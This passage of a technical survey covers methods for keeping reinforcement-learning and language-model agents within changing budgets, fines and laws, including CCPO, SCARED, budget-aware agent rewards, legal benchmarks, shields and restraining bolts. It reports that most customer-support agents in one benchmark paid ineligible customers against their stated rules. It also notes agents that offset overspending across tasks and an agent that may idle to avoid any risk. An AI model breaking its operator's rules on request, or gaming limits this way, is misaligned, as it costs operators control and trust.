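The list of numbers ψ describes the situation and the action, and the weights z depend only on the budget h. If z changes smoothly with h, data from budgets of 20 and 40 also provide information about a budget of 30.

The three-policy example shows where this can fail. The best rewards at budgets of 2, 4 and 6 are 7, 8.5 and 10, which lie on a straight line. That line correctly predicts 7.75 at a budget of 3, but at a budget of 1 it predicts 6.25. The true value is 5, because below a budget of 2 the vehicle has to start using policy C. CCPO can fit curves as well as lines, but no curve fitted to those three points would reveal the bend. Accordingly, the bound that Yao and colleagues prove on CCPO's excess cost covers only budgets between the lowest and highest in training, and it tightens as the number of training budgets grows.

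The second part trains one policy network that takes the budget as an input. For each of many budgets, the algorithm calculates improved action probabilities with a formula of the same form as Xu and Zhu's. It calculates a separate multiplier for each budget from the predicted values, without running a robot under that budget. The network then learns to reproduce these probabilities.

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on simulated robots that had to run fast between two boundaries or in a circle wider than the safe area. They collected data at budgets of 20, 40 and 60, and tested at 13 budgets from 10 to 70. One competing method simply added the budget to the state of an ordinary multiplier method. Another blended the actions of two separately trained policies, so that at a budget of 25 the robot's action was three quarters of the action for 20 and one quarter of the action for 40. The table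 gives the average cost above the limit at the ten budgets that were not in training:

| Task | CCPO | Budget added to the state | Blended actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car-Circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone-Run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant-Run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

CCPO stayed closest to the limits in four of these five tasks. In Ant-Run, blending led to almost no excess but earned less reward, 605 against 660. Across the other four tasks, blending had an average excess of 12.49 even with six trained policies instead of three, compared with 0.69 for CCPO.

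Blending the actions of two policies can be unsafe even when each action is safe on its own. If one policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average steers into it. Picking one policy at random each morning, as in the earlier examples, avoids this problem.

Both parts of CCPO seem to matter. In Ant-Run, removing the value estimation raised the excess from 3.25 to 12.01 and lowered the reward from 660 to 435. Removing the other part raised the excess only to 3.96 but lowered the reward to 465.

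The tested budgets extended only 10 units beyond the training range at each end. The lower end is still a useful comparison because the lowest tested budget, 10, is half the lowest training budget, and Cho and Sun's experiment also halved the budget, from 10 to 5. But the averages combine six budgets inside the training range with four outside it, so an average excess of 3.25 could mean 3.25 at every budget, or about 16 at the two tightest and none at the others. The environment also stayed the same, so these results cover only a change in the budget.

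### Learning from logged episodes

CCPO collects its own experience, but an operator may already have years of logs. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced the Constrained Decision Transformer, which learns from a fixed dataset. Its network learns to predict each logged action from what came before it and from the total reward and total cost still to come in that episode. To use the network, the operator replaces these totals with the reward they want and the cost they will accept.

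Liu and colleagues report that the policy adapts to different limits without retraining. However, the operator has to choose a target reward and a violation limit that a policy can meet together. In the three-policy example, a reward of 10 with no violations is impossible, and it is hard to predict what a network would do if given those targets.

### Adapting from a record of past episodes

A budget input gives the vehicle no information about an unfamiliar city. SCARED, the method introduced in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combines the remaining budget with a record of the agent's earlier episodes in the same surroundings. The agent can use this record to avoid places where it has already incurred a cost. The agent's parameters do not change after training.

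During training, each agent gets a random environment and a random budget, and runs a series of 20 or 50 episodes. The objective penalises only the episodes that exceed the budget, so staying under it in one episode doesn't offset exceeding it in another. The multiplier rises or falls according to the worst episode in the series. The proof shows that if training converges, the resulting policy is the best one within the budget, but it doesn't show that training will converge.

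The simplest test was a 9-by-9 grid in which the agent could see only its own position. Goals and obstacles were mostly near the center in training and near the edges in testing. The other four tests used simulated robots. In two of them, the robots had to find hidden goals, and in the other two they ran at speeds that were not in training. In all five tests, a higher budget led to a higher total reward. The highest cost in any episode followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. The test budgets for the grid ranged from 1 to 10, inside the training range of 1 to 15, so the grid tested new surroundings more than unfamiliar budgets.

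SCARED can also be too cautious when the budget is low. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) found that SCARED's total reward over a series of episodes in the grid stayed below 10 when the budget was near 1. Their own method, Q-Barrier, earned more than 40 while staying within the budget.

Q-Barrier adds a check to a SCARED policy. Before each action, it compares the predicted future cost with the remaining budget and lowers the probability of actions that would exceed that budget. If the remaining budget is 2 and an action's predicted future cost is 3.5, the excess is 1.5, so the action's weight falls to e^(−1.5), or about 22 percent, of its former value. Across the tested budgets, Q-Barrier earned more reward than SCARED in four of the five environments. In Half-Cheetah, it cut average cost by 81 percent but also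 cut reward by 39 percent. It exceeded the limit only at budgets near zero, where a small prediction error can cause a violation.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* compares two kinds of training data for such agents. Its agents learn by imitating a teacher that explores more when it has more budget left. Some trained on examples in which the teacher always started with the highest budget, and others on examples in which the starting budget varied. In the grid, training on varied budgets raised the reward and lowered the share of episodes over the limit by at least 8.5 percentage points. In two navigation tasks, agents trained on varied budgets reached the goal almost twice as often, but in one of those tasks their costs rose.

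Average cost was a poor measure of compliance in these experiments. In Half-Cheetah, the version of the agent that adjusts a multiplier after every episode had a lower average cost than the version that doesn't, but it exceeded its budget in 15.8 percent of episodes, compared with 12.3 percent. In Ant, it exceeded the budget about half as often, but by about twice as much each time. A regulator that counts breaches would prefer a different agent from a regulator that measures total excess.

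### When the penalty changes

To handle a change in the fine, engineers can give the policy the penalty weight λ as an input. The same experience can then train the policy for every fine, if the logs record reward and cost separately.

*Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy* (Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy of this kind. A simulated point has to reach a goal among obstacles, and its reward has four parts: reaching the goal, making progress, saving energy and avoiding collisions. The policy receives a weight between 0 and 1 for each part. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so weights of 0.25 on reward and 0.75 on cost, for example, give the same behavior as a penalty of λ = 3.

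The policy first trains with random reward weights. To get more out of each recorded step, the algorithm recalculates the step's reward under other weights and trains on the results too. A second policy then learns to choose new weights every five steps. It keeps a wide range of weights where they make little difference and narrows the range near obstacles, where a poor choice could cause a collision. In the last stage of training, the first policy stays fixed while the second learns to meet a limit on collisions. If that limit changed, an operator might therefore need to retrain only the second policy.

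The agent itself changes the weights during operation. Al Ozaibi and colleagues do not test a penalty that someone else changes, and they describe the work as preliminary. An operator could skip the second policy and enter weights that match the new fine, but they did not test how well that would work.

They also warn that switching weights partway through a run can take an agent into situations it rarely met under either set. Suppose a city doubles the speeding fine near schools at 3 p.m. A vehicle that arrives at 2:59 under the low fine may be going too fast to slow down in time. A policy trained only with constant fines would have had little practice at this, so engineers should include mid-run changes in training. Giving a policy the penalty as an input also does not guarantee any particular number of violations, for the same reasons that a fixed penalty can miss a budget.

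### How does this compare with meta-learning?

None of these works compares a budget-conditioned policy directly with Meta-CPO. The closest comparison is in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, which reports that SCARED did better in all five environments than two other meta-learning methods, Xu and Zhu's and MAML with a penalty for violations. In that paper, the other two methods performed much the same whatever their budget. Kwon and colleagues likewise found that Xu and Zhu's method had an average cost of about 6 in Half-Cheetah when the budget was 1.

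These results probably overstate the advantage for an operator whose surroundings stay the same. In three of the environments the goals and obstacles are hidden, which favors an agent that remembers earlier episodes, and the meta-learning agents kept no memory between episodes. The lack of any response to the budget is surprising, because the budget enters Xu and Zhu's formula directly. The settings may partly explain it. The maximum KL divergence is listed as 0.001, and if that limit applies to each update, a policy that chose an action half the time could move only to about 52 percent in one step. Largely the same researchers ran both comparisons, and Xu and Zhu reported strict compliance in their own tests.

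SCARED also needed a modest amount of training data, about a million steps in the grid. The meta-learning methods trained for 15,000 rounds of 20 tasks each, and even one full 30-step episode per task would add up to 9 million steps. CCPO needed training data from only three budgets, though it takes more computation than a multiplier method. For a single, final change in the law, ordinary retraining may still require fewer resources than preparing for budgets that never apply.

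The clearest advantage of a budget input is that the policy can follow the new limit from the first day of the law. In the earlier example, a vehicle using CPO committed 10 excess violations while it adapted from 9 a day to 5. A policy with an accurate budget input would commit none. The operator could also test the policy at the lower budget in advance, and would not have to install new software when the law took effect, though a regulator might not treat the policy with its new setting as the approved version. In practice the input is not perfectly accurate, as CCPO's excess costs and the car in the wrong lane show, so the operator should enter a number somewhat below the legal limit.

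Both approaches handle budgets below the training range poorly. A meta-learned policy can at least measure its costs under the new law and correct itself, while a policy that relies only on its budget input will keep making the same error. Budgets are easy to vary in a simulator, so engineers can include very strict ones in training. For a complete ban, it would be safer to switch to a policy like C that never commits the violation.

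A budget input alone is not enough if the environment changes along with the limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tested the Constrained Decision Transformer, which takes a budget as input, on unfamiliar tasks. The transformer almost never found the goal in the grid environment, and in Ant its average excess over the budget was 40.5, compared with 2.2 for an agent that used its earlier episodes. SCARED and Q-Barrier cope better with new environments, but they also have to learn where the hazards are, partly by running into them.

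## Do language-model agents keep to limits they are told?

A budget-conditioned policy receives its limit as a number, but an agent built on a language model can read it in a sentence, so an operator might set a new quota by changing the prompt. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language models to keep to budgets stated in the prompt. These budgets limit how much work an agent may do rather than how many rules it may break.

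Lamb and colleagues used two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight language model, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps, the agent carries out a user's requests by writing Python code over many turns. The budget limited either its steps (one block of code each), its API calls (requests to an app) or its tokens (the pieces of text it generates, including its reasoning). In BabyAI, a gridworld described in text, the budget limited turns. The prompt gave the total budget, and a message after each turn gave the amount left. The researchers trained a separate policy for each environment and resource, using six budgets. For the larger model in AppWorld, the step budgets ranged from 10 to 29.

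### Rewards for staying within budget

A run within budget normally earns 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails. The reward designs differ mainly in how they treat a run that goes over. The table shows five of them for a budget of 20 steps and a run that takes 30, with the learned prices at their highest permitted values:

| Treatment of overspending | Success in 30 steps | Failure in 30 steps | Average gap to the best design |
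|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 3.33 points |
| Fixed negative reward | −1 | −1 | 6.00 points |
| Sigmoid penalty, which grows smoothly with the excess | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 points |
| Learned price for each budget | 0 | −1 | 7.46 points |
| Learned price plus a penalty for the size of the excess | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.92 points |

The last column gives test results. For each budget, the gap is the difference in percentage points between a design's success rate within budget and the best design's. Lamb and colleagues averaged these gaps over budgets and then over eight combinations of model, environment and resource.

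If c is the amount spent divided by the budget, and R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the sigmoid design gives an overspending run

R + 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The penalty is zero when c = 1 and approaches 1 as the excess grows. The learned multiplier rises when the agent exceeds a particular budget in more than 5 percent of runs.

Lamb and colleagues explain why a learned penalty works better with a size penalty added. Their training algorithm compares eight runs of the same task under the same budget and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail and exceed the budget, they all receive the same learned penalty, so their scores are equal and the agent learns nothing from them. A size penalty still ranks a run of 22 steps above one of 35. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the zero-reward design also gives such runs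 equal scores and did much better than the learned penalty alone.

Lamb and colleagues cap the learned penalty weights so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. That order is reasonable when the budget limits computing effort, but under a legal limit, a delivery that requires an offence should score below no delivery. Of the five designs, only the fixed negative reward ranks them that way.

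### Why each budget needs its own constraint

The 5 percent allowance applies to each of the six budgets separately. If it applied to all runs together, and the six budgets were equally common, an agent could exceed the tightest budget in 30 percent of the runs with that budget and never exceed the other five, because the average would still be 5 percent. Training would favor this kind of pattern because extra steps are most useful when the budget is tight, while an agent with 29 steps may well finish without them.

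Meta-CPO's outer budget condition has the same weakness, because it too limits only an average over tasks.

Separate constraints prevent this trade between budgets, but at any one budget an agent can still overspend on hard tasks and make up for it on easy ones. Because the penalty for overspending is capped, training also may not bring overspending down to 5 percent.

### What training changed

Telling an untrained model its budget did not reliably keep it within that budget. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37 percent of AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one 19 percent. Under token budgets, the larger model stayed within the limit in fewer than half of its runs. Lamb and colleagues also trained agents with the budget in the prompt but a reward based only on task success. These agents completed more tasks, but their resource use changed little with the stated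 budget, and they often exceeded it.

The better budget-dependent rewards improved both success within budget and compliance. The learned price with a size penalty came closest to the best result on average, while the sigmoid penalty most often had the highest success rate at a particular budget. The fixed negative reward generally produced the best compliance. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this reward makes an agent hesitate near the limit and give up some tasks it could have finished in time. An operator facing a legal limit would probably accept that loss.

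The exact ranking is uncertain because most comparisons used one training run per design. Across three training runs of a weaker design, the success rate varied by about ten points at intermediate budgets. The difference between average gaps of 2.92 and 3.33 points could easily be chance.

Another design stopped every training run at the limit. Its average gap was 7.56 points, more than twice that of the zero-reward design, which let runs go over budget but gave those that did no reward. A cutoff keeps every training run within the limit, so the agent never learns from overspending. This is a reason to let agents exceed limits while they train in a simulator.

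Trained agents from three of the designs also made more API calls per step when they had fewer steps, averaging about 1.9 with 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. Agents trained on task success alone made about one call per step at every budget. The prompt advised all the agents to combine calls, and no experiment separated the effect of this advice from the effect of training.

### New budgets and new tasks

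In AppWorld, Lamb and colleagues tested step budgets from 4 to 36, including some between the training values and some outside their range. The better designs kept their advantage over both the untrained models and those trained on success alone. The same was true for API calls. The new token budgets were all within the training range, and no new budgets were tested in BabyAI.

Without further training, the agents also attempted 3,116 scenarios from ASTRA, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars, messages and contacts. The budgets ranged from 2 to 14 steps, and most were below the lowest one in training, although ASTRA's tasks may also need fewer steps. The better designs again generally had higher success within budget and better compliance than the two comparison models. The agents still acted by writing Python code, as in training.

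### A step is not an offence

None of these experiments counts legal violations, and success at rationing steps may not carry over to obeying a law. An agent has to use steps to accomplish anything and does nothing wrong by using its whole budget, whereas a law usually allows no violations.

Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that compliance was imperfect and that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff. A program can easily count 20 steps and block the next one, but to enforce a speeding quota it would have to recognise each offence before the vehicle committed it. Lamb and colleagues also kept the total budget fixed within each run, so they did not test a limit that changes while the agent works.

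### Models trained on particular statutes

Other researchers have trained language models to judge cases under actual laws rather than to act under a limit. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used cases under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act and HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. The model read each case and decided whether the law permitted the conduct, prohibited it or did not apply. It first learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and was then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

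| Law | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 88.05% | 91.71% | 92.19% |
| HIPAA | 76.74% | 86.04% | 88.37% |
| EU AI Act | 47.16% | 84.33% | 84.33% |

Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. The HIPAA data contained only 211 cases, and only a fifth of them were used for testing, so the last gain for that law amounts to about one more correct answer. The GDPR scores also look better than they are, because 78 percent of those cases were violations and a model that always answered "prohibited" would have scored about 78 percent.

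A later benchmark, presented in *Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025), avoids this imbalance. A language model wrote one permitted and one prohibited case for each chain of provisions in the EU AI Act and the GDPR. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on half of the cases correctly judged 66.86 percent of the remaining AI Act cases and 77.27 percent of the remaining GDPR cases, up 10.45 and 11.85 points from before training. Guessing would give 50 percent. The trained model still misjudged about a third of the AI Act cases, so it would be a poor judge of whether an agent's next action was legal.

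Neither study reports a test under an amended law. A model that has learned verdicts under one version of a law could easily repeat them after the law changes.

### When the written rule changes

Tests of whether language-model agents keep to limits they are told are still uncommon. *NitiBench+* (2026) surveyed 53 legal benchmarks and found that nine identify the version of the statute behind an answer, but none grades a model on the version.

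In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) edited statutes in 31 different ways and checked whether five models that predict court judgments changed their predictions when they should. The models were reliable when an edit should have made no difference, but struggled when it should have changed the outcome. Large language models adapted better only when the edit changed the sentence for an offence, for example by altering a number. Of the 31 edits, this is the closest to a changed fine. All the models also did worse when an edit was implicit rather than explicit, which suggests that they may rely on matching keywords.

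Results for environmental law were somewhat better. One task in *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the facts of a case but changes the legal provision, such as the range of a fine. The five best models scored 69.9 to 77.6 out of 100 on this task. They scored 82.8 to 89.4 at identifying the type of penalty in ordinary cases, but the two tasks differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of the legal change.

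Models may also apply the old law they learned in training. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that three chatbots answered 80 to 100 percent of questions correctly in two areas of settled contract law, but only 50 to 70 percent on a 2018 amendment and related developments. The second group had only ten questions, but the errors tended to follow the pre-amendment law.

Putting a new rule in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will apply it, according to *SingGuard* (2026). It trains a guard model, which checks content against a policy, on the same content under different versions of the policy, much like training a robot on many budgets. Because a text may be unsafe under one version and safe under another, the model can't succeed by memorising a verdict for each text. The guard models in *DynaGuard* (2025) and *BabelSafe* (2026) also read the current rules when they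 make a decision. *DynaGuard* reports strong results on rules that were not in training. *BabelSafe* trained its model on both the original rules and rules added later, and the model scored 0.97 out of 1 on user requests under each set. This shows that the model retained both sets, but not that it could follow a rule it had never seen.

Some developers train a company's policy into the model to keep the prompt short, but this makes the policy harder to change later. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) tests whether a model trained on one set of rules can follow changed rules given in the prompt. The model trained with the paper's method followed the new rules better than every alternative tested. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar test, in which the prompt lists the parts of the learned policy that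 have changed.

No published test appears to give a language-model agent a legal quota, change it and count the agent's violations. Okamoto and colleagues varied the fine in their prompts, but not a quota. The closest test of agents that act under changing rules concerns company policies. In *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), AI systems built customer-support agents and then updated them as a simulated company revised its rules. In the larger of two such tests, the company was an airline with more than 10,000 documents, including outdated drafts.

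Agents that searched the airline's original documents did 11 to 13 points worse on requests governed by changed rules than on those governed by entirely new ones. The drop was only 3 to 7 points for agents whose builders had condensed the documents into notes, a graph or prompts and rewritten these after each change. Old versions of rules lowered performance even when the agent also had every current rule it needed. Such agents resolved about seven in ten requests, but only about one in three once they held six or more outdated versions. An operator should therefore remove the old limit from an agent's instructions when adding the new one.

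Most failures occurred even though the agent had the right rule. In some tests, customers who did not qualify for a payment politely asked the agent to skip a 72-hour cancellation rule or make an exception for a family member. About nine in ten agents paid them, often with the relevant rule in their instructions. For most of the few agents that refused, the builders had required a check of each condition before payment. An operator that tells an agent about a new legal limit would need a similar check before any action that could break that limit.

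## What if the change is unannounced, or is not a change of number?

An operator can give an agent a new limit only if the operator knows what it is. Police can start enforcing an old speed limit more strictly without telling anyone, which raises the expected fine λ while the published fine stays the same. Other changes can't be entered as a new number. If a new rule bans placing orders with the intent to cancel them, whether an order breaks the rule depends on why the agent placed it, which neither λ nor h describes.

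### Inferring enforcement from tickets

In the first delivery example, the medium policy earned $410 a day with two violations and the slow policy earned $400 with none. The medium policy is better as long as λ is below $5. With a $200 fine, λ is $4 if police catch one violation in fifty and $20 if they catch one in ten. Suppose the operator starts with a 5 percent suspicion that enforcement has become strict, then counts the tickets from a month's 60 violations. Bayes' rule gives:

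| Tickets | Probability of strict enforcement | Expected λ | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | $4.03 | Medium |
| 3 | 4.9% | $4.78 | Medium |
| 4 | 22% | $7.49 | Slow |
| 5 | 60% | $13.65 | Slow |

After four tickets, enforcement is probably still lenient, but the vehicle should slow down anyway, because needless caution costs $2 a day while speeding under strict enforcement costs $30. If tickets take a month to arrive, the operator loses about $900 before it has any evidence. A vehicle that has stopped speeding gets no tickets, so the operator can't tell when enforcement relaxes again.

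*Learning Regulatory-Aware Agentic Policies via Endogenous Constraint Discovery*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, presents a method for this kind of problem called endogenous constraint discovery (ECD). ECD assumes that the constraints are unstated and change over time, and that the agent learns of them only through rare, delayed signals. The agent learns a policy, beliefs about the current regulatory regime, and a predictor of violations at the same time. It treats regulatory risk as a gap in its knowledge, so it acts more cautiously when the regime is unclear.

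In a synthetic financial market, ECD committed half as many regulatory violations as agents with fixed constraints, and its trading performance remained competitive. Agents with fixed constraints are easy to beat when the rules change, so the result is stronger evidence for adapting in general than for ECD's particular method.

An agent that learns from enforcement learns what the regulator punishes, which may be less than what the law forbids. If enforcement lapses, the agent could conclude that the conduct is now allowed. An operator that treats the fine as marking a limit, rather than as the price of breaking the rule, doesn't need to infer anything from enforcement. I think learning from enforcement is easier to justify when the written rule is vague, because past enforcement then helps show what the rule means.

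### Slowing down before conditions change

ECD responds to signals that have already arrived. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes LILAC+, which instead forecasts how conditions will change and restricts the agent if it may be unable to adapt in time.

In his driving test, the conditions are traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the noise in the vehicle's sensors. A simple model counts how often each combination has followed another and predicts the most likely sequence. LILAC+ then calculates

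ρ = speed of adaptation required / speed the agent can manage

LILAC+ estimates how fast the agent can adapt from the largest recent change it handled without an emergency fallback. The ratio ρ is the adaptation speed the forecast requires divided by the speed the agent can manage, so a required speed of 0.3 and a manageable speed of 0.2 give a ρ of 1.5. When ρ is above 1, LILAC+ tightens its limits on following distance, time to collision, closing speed and the gap needed to merge.

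It also divides the remaining budget B over the N steps still to come:

allowance per step = (B / N) / (1 + αR + β · max(0, ρ − 1))

R is the predicted risk, and α and β are weights. If the delivery vehicle has four violations left for eight hours, an even share is 0.5 violations an hour. With R = 1, ρ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2, the allowance falls to 0.17 an hour. A safety layer replaces any action that breaks one of these limits.

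Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated vehicle merging onto a highway, with 30 runs from ten random seeds:

| Agent | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints achieved most of the reduction in violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the rest but lowered reward by another 8 percent. For an operator willing to trade violations against reward, that is worthwhile only if avoiding each violation is worth more than about 3 units of reward. LILAC+ also kept slightly less distance from other vehicles overall than the fixed constraints did, which suggests that it was cautious at the right moments rather than more cautious throughout.

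The software read the current conditions directly from the simulator, so the test did not show whether an agent can detect an unannounced change. A real operator has no such direct reading of how many police officers are on duty. The runs also varied traffic conditions rather than the law. Tomashevskiy warns that the constraints may be wrong when a change is abrupt or unlike anything the predictor has seen, and an enforcement campaign could easily be both.

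### What theory guarantees when constraints drift

Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if an opponent can choose new constraints in each episode, no algorithm can guarantee that both its average regret and its average constraint violation shrink to zero. Regret here is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the constraints on average. Later work therefore restricts how the constraints can change or guarantees less reward.

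Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, assume a known limit on the total amount of change. Their algorithm restarts its estimates at regular intervals so that old data do not distort them. If conditions switch S times in M episodes, their bounds on average regret and excess cost are roughly proportional to (S/M)^(1/3) when states and actions are finite, so changes must be eight times as rare to halve the bounds. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) does not require knowing the total change in advance, but without that knowledge one of its bounds falls by only 25 percent when the number of episodes rises tenfold. Both results let an episode under budget offset one over budget.

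Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) do not allow such offsets in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*. Their bounds on total regret and total excess grow with √T + C, where T is the number of episodes and C adds up how far each episode's average rewards and costs are from the closest constant values. A one-week crackdown adds seven days of deviation to C. A permanent change in the middle of the year adds about 182. The bound then gives little information, so it suits temporary disturbances better than new laws.

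*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that average excess cost shrinks to zero even when constraints change arbitrarily, again letting costs below the limit offset costs above it. The guaranteed reward is only a fraction m/(1 + m) of the best unconstrained reward, where m, between 0 and 1, is the margin by which some policy meets every constraint. A margin of 0.25 guarantees 20 percent, and even a margin of 1 guarantees only half. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) studies stricter limits, starting from a policy known to be safe, but its constraints come from a fixed distribution and so do not drift.

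### Laws that need memory, causes or intent

A new law can also require information that the old cost function and policy never used. Ashton sorts laws by what a learning agent needs in order to obey them:

| Type of law | Example | What the agent needs besides the current state |
|---|---|---|
| State restriction | Drive below 30 miles per hour in a town | Usually nothing |
| Caused state | A trading algorithm must not create or contribute to a disorderly market | A causal model |
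| Action sequence | Careless driving | Memory |
| Actions that lead to a state | Causing death by careless driving | Memory, possibly a causal model |
| Inchoate offence (an offence without a completed harm) | Attempted murder | Memory, predictions and a causal model |
| Intent | Placing orders with the intent to cancel them, known as spoofing | All of these and a definition of intent |

A rule that depends on past events usually requires a new policy input. Suppose a law requires a vehicle to report a collision before leaving the scene. If the policy's inputs do not show whether there has been an unreported collision, no penalty can teach it when driving away is illegal. Engineers could add that input with its weights initially set to zero, so the policy's behavior starts out unchanged, and then train the policy to use it.

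A rule against causing a disorderly market needs a different cost function. If the system records a cost whenever the market is disorderly, it also penalises the agent for crashes it did not cause, and Ashton warns that this makes learning less efficient. Suppose prices fall by 5 percent in a minute while the agent is selling. Engineers could simulate the same minute without the agent's orders. If prices still fall by 4 percent, the agent contributed one percentage point. This works only if the simulated traders respond as real ones would.

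Intent is even harder to capture in a cost function. Two agents may each place a large order and cancel it a second later, one because the price moved and the other because it had planned to cancel all along. If the market conditions and actions are the same, the cost C(s, a) is also the same. Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends an outcome if its action foreseeably causes the outcome and the agent aims for it. He suggests inferring the aim from the values the agent has learned to assign to states.

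A cost based on intent would depend on the policy itself and could change every time training changed the policy. CPO and Meta-CPO assume a cost that depends only on states and actions, so engineers could not add intent as just another cost function. Some legal tests also depend on what an agent should have foreseen, rather than what it did foresee. Ashton points out that such tests require an accurate predictive model, which would stop an agent from excusing its conduct with a false one.

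### Keeping the rules outside the policy

Engineers can keep the rules in a separate program instead of training each law into the policy. One such program is a shield, which filters the available actions during training or replaces illegal ones after deployment. Ashton describes shields that combine a model of the surroundings with rules written in temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "always" and "until". Engineers can edit a rule without retraining the policy if the shield's model includes everything the new rule refers to.

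Editing only the shield may reduce reward more than retraining the policy would. Suppose the quickest route to a customer takes 10 minutes along the street outside a school, and the best alternative takes 12. After the city closes the street, a vehicle with a retrained policy loses 2 minutes. A vehicle with the old policy and a new shield drives toward the school for 4 minutes, then has to turn back when the shield blocks the street, so the trip takes perhaps 16 minutes. An operator could still use the shield to comply from the first day while retraining the policy in a simulator.

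Shields also take a lot of computing time to check what may follow each action. Where outcomes are uncertain, engineers must choose how much risk to allow. A strict filter used during training can also keep the agent from finding better behavior. Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, criticize external filters for overriding actions and requiring prior knowledge of the system. They instead scale the agent's actions according to predicted constraint violations.

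A normative supervisor is similar but applies legal or ethical reasoning at each decision. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes one for the game Pac-Man, with the added rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. The supervisor translates the rules and the current position into defeasible deontic logic, which represents obligations and permissions that can have exceptions. A theorem prover then checks which moves comply. The paper also presents a version with a different logical solver and tests it on more complicated norms.

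Because the rules are separate from the game-playing policy, an edit can take effect at the next move. However, the system must run a logical computation at every decision, and reward falls as it does under a shield because the policy still plans for the old rules.

The same idea applies to agents that use software tools. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes writing each regulatory obligation as a specification with its source, the condition to check, the point at which to check it and the response. The constraint then operates while the agent runs, instead of appearing only in its prompt or in a later audit. Such an external check has access to an order but not to the reason for it, so it cannot by itself enforce a rule about intent.

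### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt is a set of rules, separate from an agent's own goals, that the agent learns to follow during training (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018, *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*). An authority writes the rules in temporal logic, and the agent earns extra reward for satisfying them. The rules may refer to different features of the world from those the agent observes for its own task.

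*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) replaces rewards for compliance with penalties for violations, because an agent rewarded for complying may prolong its run to collect more reward.

A bolt provides the memory needed to apply Ashton's action-sequence laws. It converts each rule into a small machine that tracks the relevant history, and adds the machine's state to the policy's inputs. For the duty to report a collision, the machine records whether a report is still due, and driving away incurs a penalty only while the report is due.

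Editing the text of a rule does not change what the agent has learned. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) acknowledges that the 2024 version needs retraining when norms change. It introduces ordered bolts, which treat each norm as a separate objective and calculate the penalties needed to enforce a given order of priority. These bolts support norm updates, and the best policies are guaranteed to minimise violations in that order. The calculation builds on an algorithm that finds the best policies for all possible weightings of the objectives, so engineers may be able to reuse its results when only the priorities change. If a new rule requires the agent to remember something new, the agent would still face situations it has not learned to handle.

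The calculation is also practical only for small problems. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) use neural networks and search by trial and error for penalties that produce a compliant policy. Revising a rule could therefore mean repeating the search, with a training run for each set of penalties tried.

They also found a problem with strict priorities. If every useful action carries some risk of breaking the most important norm, the agent may ignore its task and all lesser norms to reduce that risk slightly. A delivery vehicle whose first priority was to avoid hitting pedestrians might stay in the depot. They therefore allow a large improvement on a lesser norm to outweigh a small loss on a more important one.

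### Planning with penalties

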